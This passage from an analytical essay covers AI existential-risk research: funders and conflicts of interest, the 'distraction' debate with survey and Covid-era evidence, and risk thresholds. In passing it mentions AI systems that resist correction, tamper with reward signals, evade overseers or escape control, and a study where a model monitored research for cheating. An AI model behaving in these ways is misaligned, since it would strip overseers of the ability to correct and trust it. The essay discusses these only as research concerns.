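Cremer and Kemp point out that billionaires paid for much of the field and sometimes advised its institutions. Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune in technology, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

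Concentrated funding is still a weakness, because the same organisation, now Coefficient Giving, supplies more than half of the money in Manifund's totals. If a funder that large misjudges an approach, few others can fund it instead. Researchers also have a reason not to criticise its opinions. New donors should help a little, provided they don't all take advice from the same people.

Ties to AI companies also create conflicts of interest. The Anthropic study used Anthropic's models as researchers, and one of them also monitored the work for cheating. The company benefits if people believe that AI can help make AI safe. But nobody outside Anthropic could have run the most realistic experiment without access to an unfinished version of its model. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work on small open models, but they can't check the experiment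 on Opus 4.8 in the same way.

Researchers with full access to a company's AI models usually work for that company, while independent researchers usually have less access. Government institutes can narrow this gap if the law or an agreement lets them test models before release. Even then, they can have financial ties to AI companies, some of which help fund Britain's Alignment Project.

The same funders also pay for criticism. Some members of Desai's team worked at Microsoft Research, and the team lists Coefficient Giving, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its supporters. Their conclusion that a widely reported bias score may measure reasoning is awkward for companies that publish the score. One paper doesn't prove that funding has no influence, because we can't see the projects that researchers decided not to propose. Public money, several independent funders and a right to publish unwelcome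 results would reduce that influence without abolishing the field.

### Safety research outside the field

Much AI safety research has nothing to do with existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers in detail, selected from nearly 2,800, and sorts them into eight types of risk, from attacks that fool a model to unsafe behaviour while an agent is learning. The largest group deals with noisy or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled examples. The paper compares this research to safety engineering in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

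"AI Safety for Everyone" argues that presenting AI safety as mainly about extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It says this framing could also lead people who doubt the extinction forecasts to oppose sensible precautions. The paper recommends keeping work on existential risk as one part of a broader field.

The review shows that a dedicated programme would be foolish to ignore other engineers, but it doesn't show that their work already deals adequately with loss of control. Systems that resist correction or interfere with their own reward signals fall under "undesirable behaviour", the smallest of the eight groups. Research on agents whose goals don't match people's preferences is in a separate, larger group. Making a model robust to mislabelled photographs makes it more reliable, but does little to stop a capable agent from evading its overseers.

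The review probably undercounts research on loss of control, because it mainly searched peer-reviewed papers and much of that work is published elsewhere. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth in AI safety. Its search terms had the opposite bias, since they included "robust", which many papers use to mean ordinary reliability.

Some methods from the wider literature are directly useful for controlling advanced systems. Engineers have long used mathematical proofs to check that software stays within set limits, and researchers who study attacks on image classifiers know how often defences fail against an opponent who adapts to them. A funder could pay such specialists to attack a proposed shutdown mechanism, whatever their views on the extinction forecasts.

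## Does attention to AI catastrophe crowd out other problems?

Even a well-run AI programme could do harm if it took attention, money or people away from something more urgent. In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) picks out two complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI and investors to fund it, while weakening the case for regulation. The other is that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

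Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the objection a month later in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They start from undisputed limits: governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also copy one another's focus, so attention tends to concentrate. An outcome as severe as extinction could therefore draw attention away from mass surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs, and also from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

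They add that a rule written for one danger can get in the way of dealing with another. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help stop a system from spreading beyond human control, but could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Their title suggests a broader conclusion, but they want some research on existential risk to continue, and deny only that superintelligence should be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

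Other critics stressed urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, described the warnings as science fiction "dressed up as science" and wanted people to focus on harms AI already causes.

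Whether attention to AI catastrophe crowds out other problems is a factual question, and the answer may differ for public concern, for policymakers' time, and for money and talent.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether reading about AI catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Each treatment group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

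The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
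| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the top row and the 0.18 result remained significant.

The −0.42 suggests that people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the larger June experiment asked the same question and found no such fall. Its margin of error makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The June participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones, both for how capable AI was of causing them and for how likely they were.

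The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the study to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Participants saw five headlines once, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. The main results also compare AI risks with each other, so they don't show whether reading about AI makes people care less about nuclear war. Hoes's own summary, in a University of Zurich press release, was that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

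Research on Covid-19 gives a better idea of how unrelated dangers compete for attention. Under the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their concern about old ones. Concern about climate change had fallen after the 2008 recession, and the pandemic was a much bigger shock.

For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, about the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

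*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change didn't. A poster on an earlier stage of the work (Sisco, 2020) reported the same pattern for terrorism. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less climate content as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

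*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022), however, found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change as Covid cases and deaths rose, and concluded that worry is limited. But the tone of tweets measures worry less directly than asking people does. Worry can also spread from one danger to another, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalisation. The 0.18 increase in the first AI experiment would fit this effect.

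A pandemic that closed schools and filled hospitals barely reduced worry about climate change, so articles about superintelligence probably won't reduce worry about nuclear war. Such articles may not even hold people's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. However, attention is easier to displace than worry, and newspapers and parliaments can deal with only so many issues at once.

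### Policymakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction objection as a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies to steer discussion towards the future, and politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The other premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

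They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives in many industries have long had influence over policy, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play risks down. Talking up an extinction risk would be an odd way to avoid regulation, since it gives politicians a reason to regulate.

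This shows that the critics haven't proved their case, but they could still be right. ChatGPT and talk of extinction arrived close together, so it is hard to separate their effects, and Swoboda and colleagues don't test their own explanation either. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. They accept that some distraction is possible but see no evidence that it has been large.

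AI policy has covered both catastrophic risks and other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as the safety of powerful models, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He signed a narrower one a year later. The European Union's AI Act bans practices such as social scoring, sets rules for AI used in hiring, and places separate duties on developers whose models could pose "systemic" risks.

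International meetings have focused more on catastrophe. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, and compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution.

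The British government also narrowed the work of its AI institute in February 2025, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Of these examples, this comes closest to the displacement that critics feared. But the government said it was mostly concerned about criminals and hostile states using AI for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons, so it wasn't simply responding to fears of a machine takeover.

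Neither a list of laws nor a survey experiment can show what politicians would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction. Survey participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to leave something out. Officials also answer to lobbyists, donors and party leaders, who may care about different things from the public. A more informative study would compare hearings, staff and enforcement budgets before and after May 2023, in legislatures that took up extinction risk and in others that didn't. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues attempted this.

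### Money and talent

Someone who spends a year on the control of AI systems can't spend the same year improving laboratory safety, so individuals always face a trade-off. But the objection depends on whether attention to AI catastrophe leaves other fields with fewer people and less money, and the evidence on that is limited.

The clearest case of crowding out is 80,000 Hours' move to AI. But the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security for reasons unrelated to AI, and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown alongside its AI grants.

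Groups that work on AI's present harms also seem to have gained funding in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give over $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been made before extinction was in the news. The figures also don't cover the three years since.

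Even a small diversion of money could do a lot of damage to a small field. If 2% of the expected growth in AI safety funding between 2025 and 2026 would otherwise have gone to nuclear work, the loss would be about $26 million, almost as much as all recorded nuclear philanthropy in 2021. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 2%, 20% or zero, because donors rarely report what they would have funded instead.

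The competition for people is probably strongest between work on AI catastrophe and work on other AI problems. Few machine-learning researchers working on catastrophe would otherwise have become arms-control negotiators, but many could have studied surveillance or biased lending decisions.

### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals had warned that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected to the warning, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1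 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price thinks people should want much better odds than that for AI. He suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the risk aside carries the heavier burden of proof. He compares this to emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. But a false alarm in a hospital leads to a few tests and an overnight stay, and the distraction objection is that a false alarm about AI would waste far more. Price's rule is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it, and it clearly applies to nuclear war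 and pandemics too.

Richards and colleagues compare worrying about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Infinite losses do make such calculations useless, but the case for work on AI doesn't depend on them. Jones's cost-benefit method, for example, counts only people alive today. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

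Richards and colleagues also note that society spends relatively little on asteroids because a major strike is improbable. On the published estimates, that comparison supports their opponents. Governments already pay for telescopes to look for large asteroids, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics considered an AI catastrophe much more likely than a large asteroid strike is estimated to be. This won't persuade someone who thinks the sceptics' figure is a baseless guess, so the dispute about distraction is largely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

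### Do present harms crowd out catastrophe?

Richards and colleagues say that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, and that "The converse is not true." They think the idea of extinction is so extreme that it distorts people's judgement in a way that biased software does not. But the limits they describe apply in both directions. A legislature that spends its session on deepfakes has less time to consider how AI companies protect their most dangerous models from theft. Participants in the survey experiments also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so politicians who follow public opinion would neglect catastrophe first.

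Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 gives a little support to the converse charge, that attention to present harms crowds out concern about catastrophe. He objected partly because the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. His other reason was the burden on California's AI companies, which has nothing to do with present harms. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of crowding out either.

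Some work addresses both AI's current problems and the risk of catastrophe. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, some of these problems are already part of the existential risk. Richards and colleagues themselves expect research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems to be useful soon. Price compares ignoring either short-term or long-term risks to "tying one hand behind our back", and so recommends that the same community study them together.

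Other work doesn't overlap. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but do little against a system that escapes control. A regulator with one team of engineers would have to choose between checking the data and testing the shutdown mechanism.
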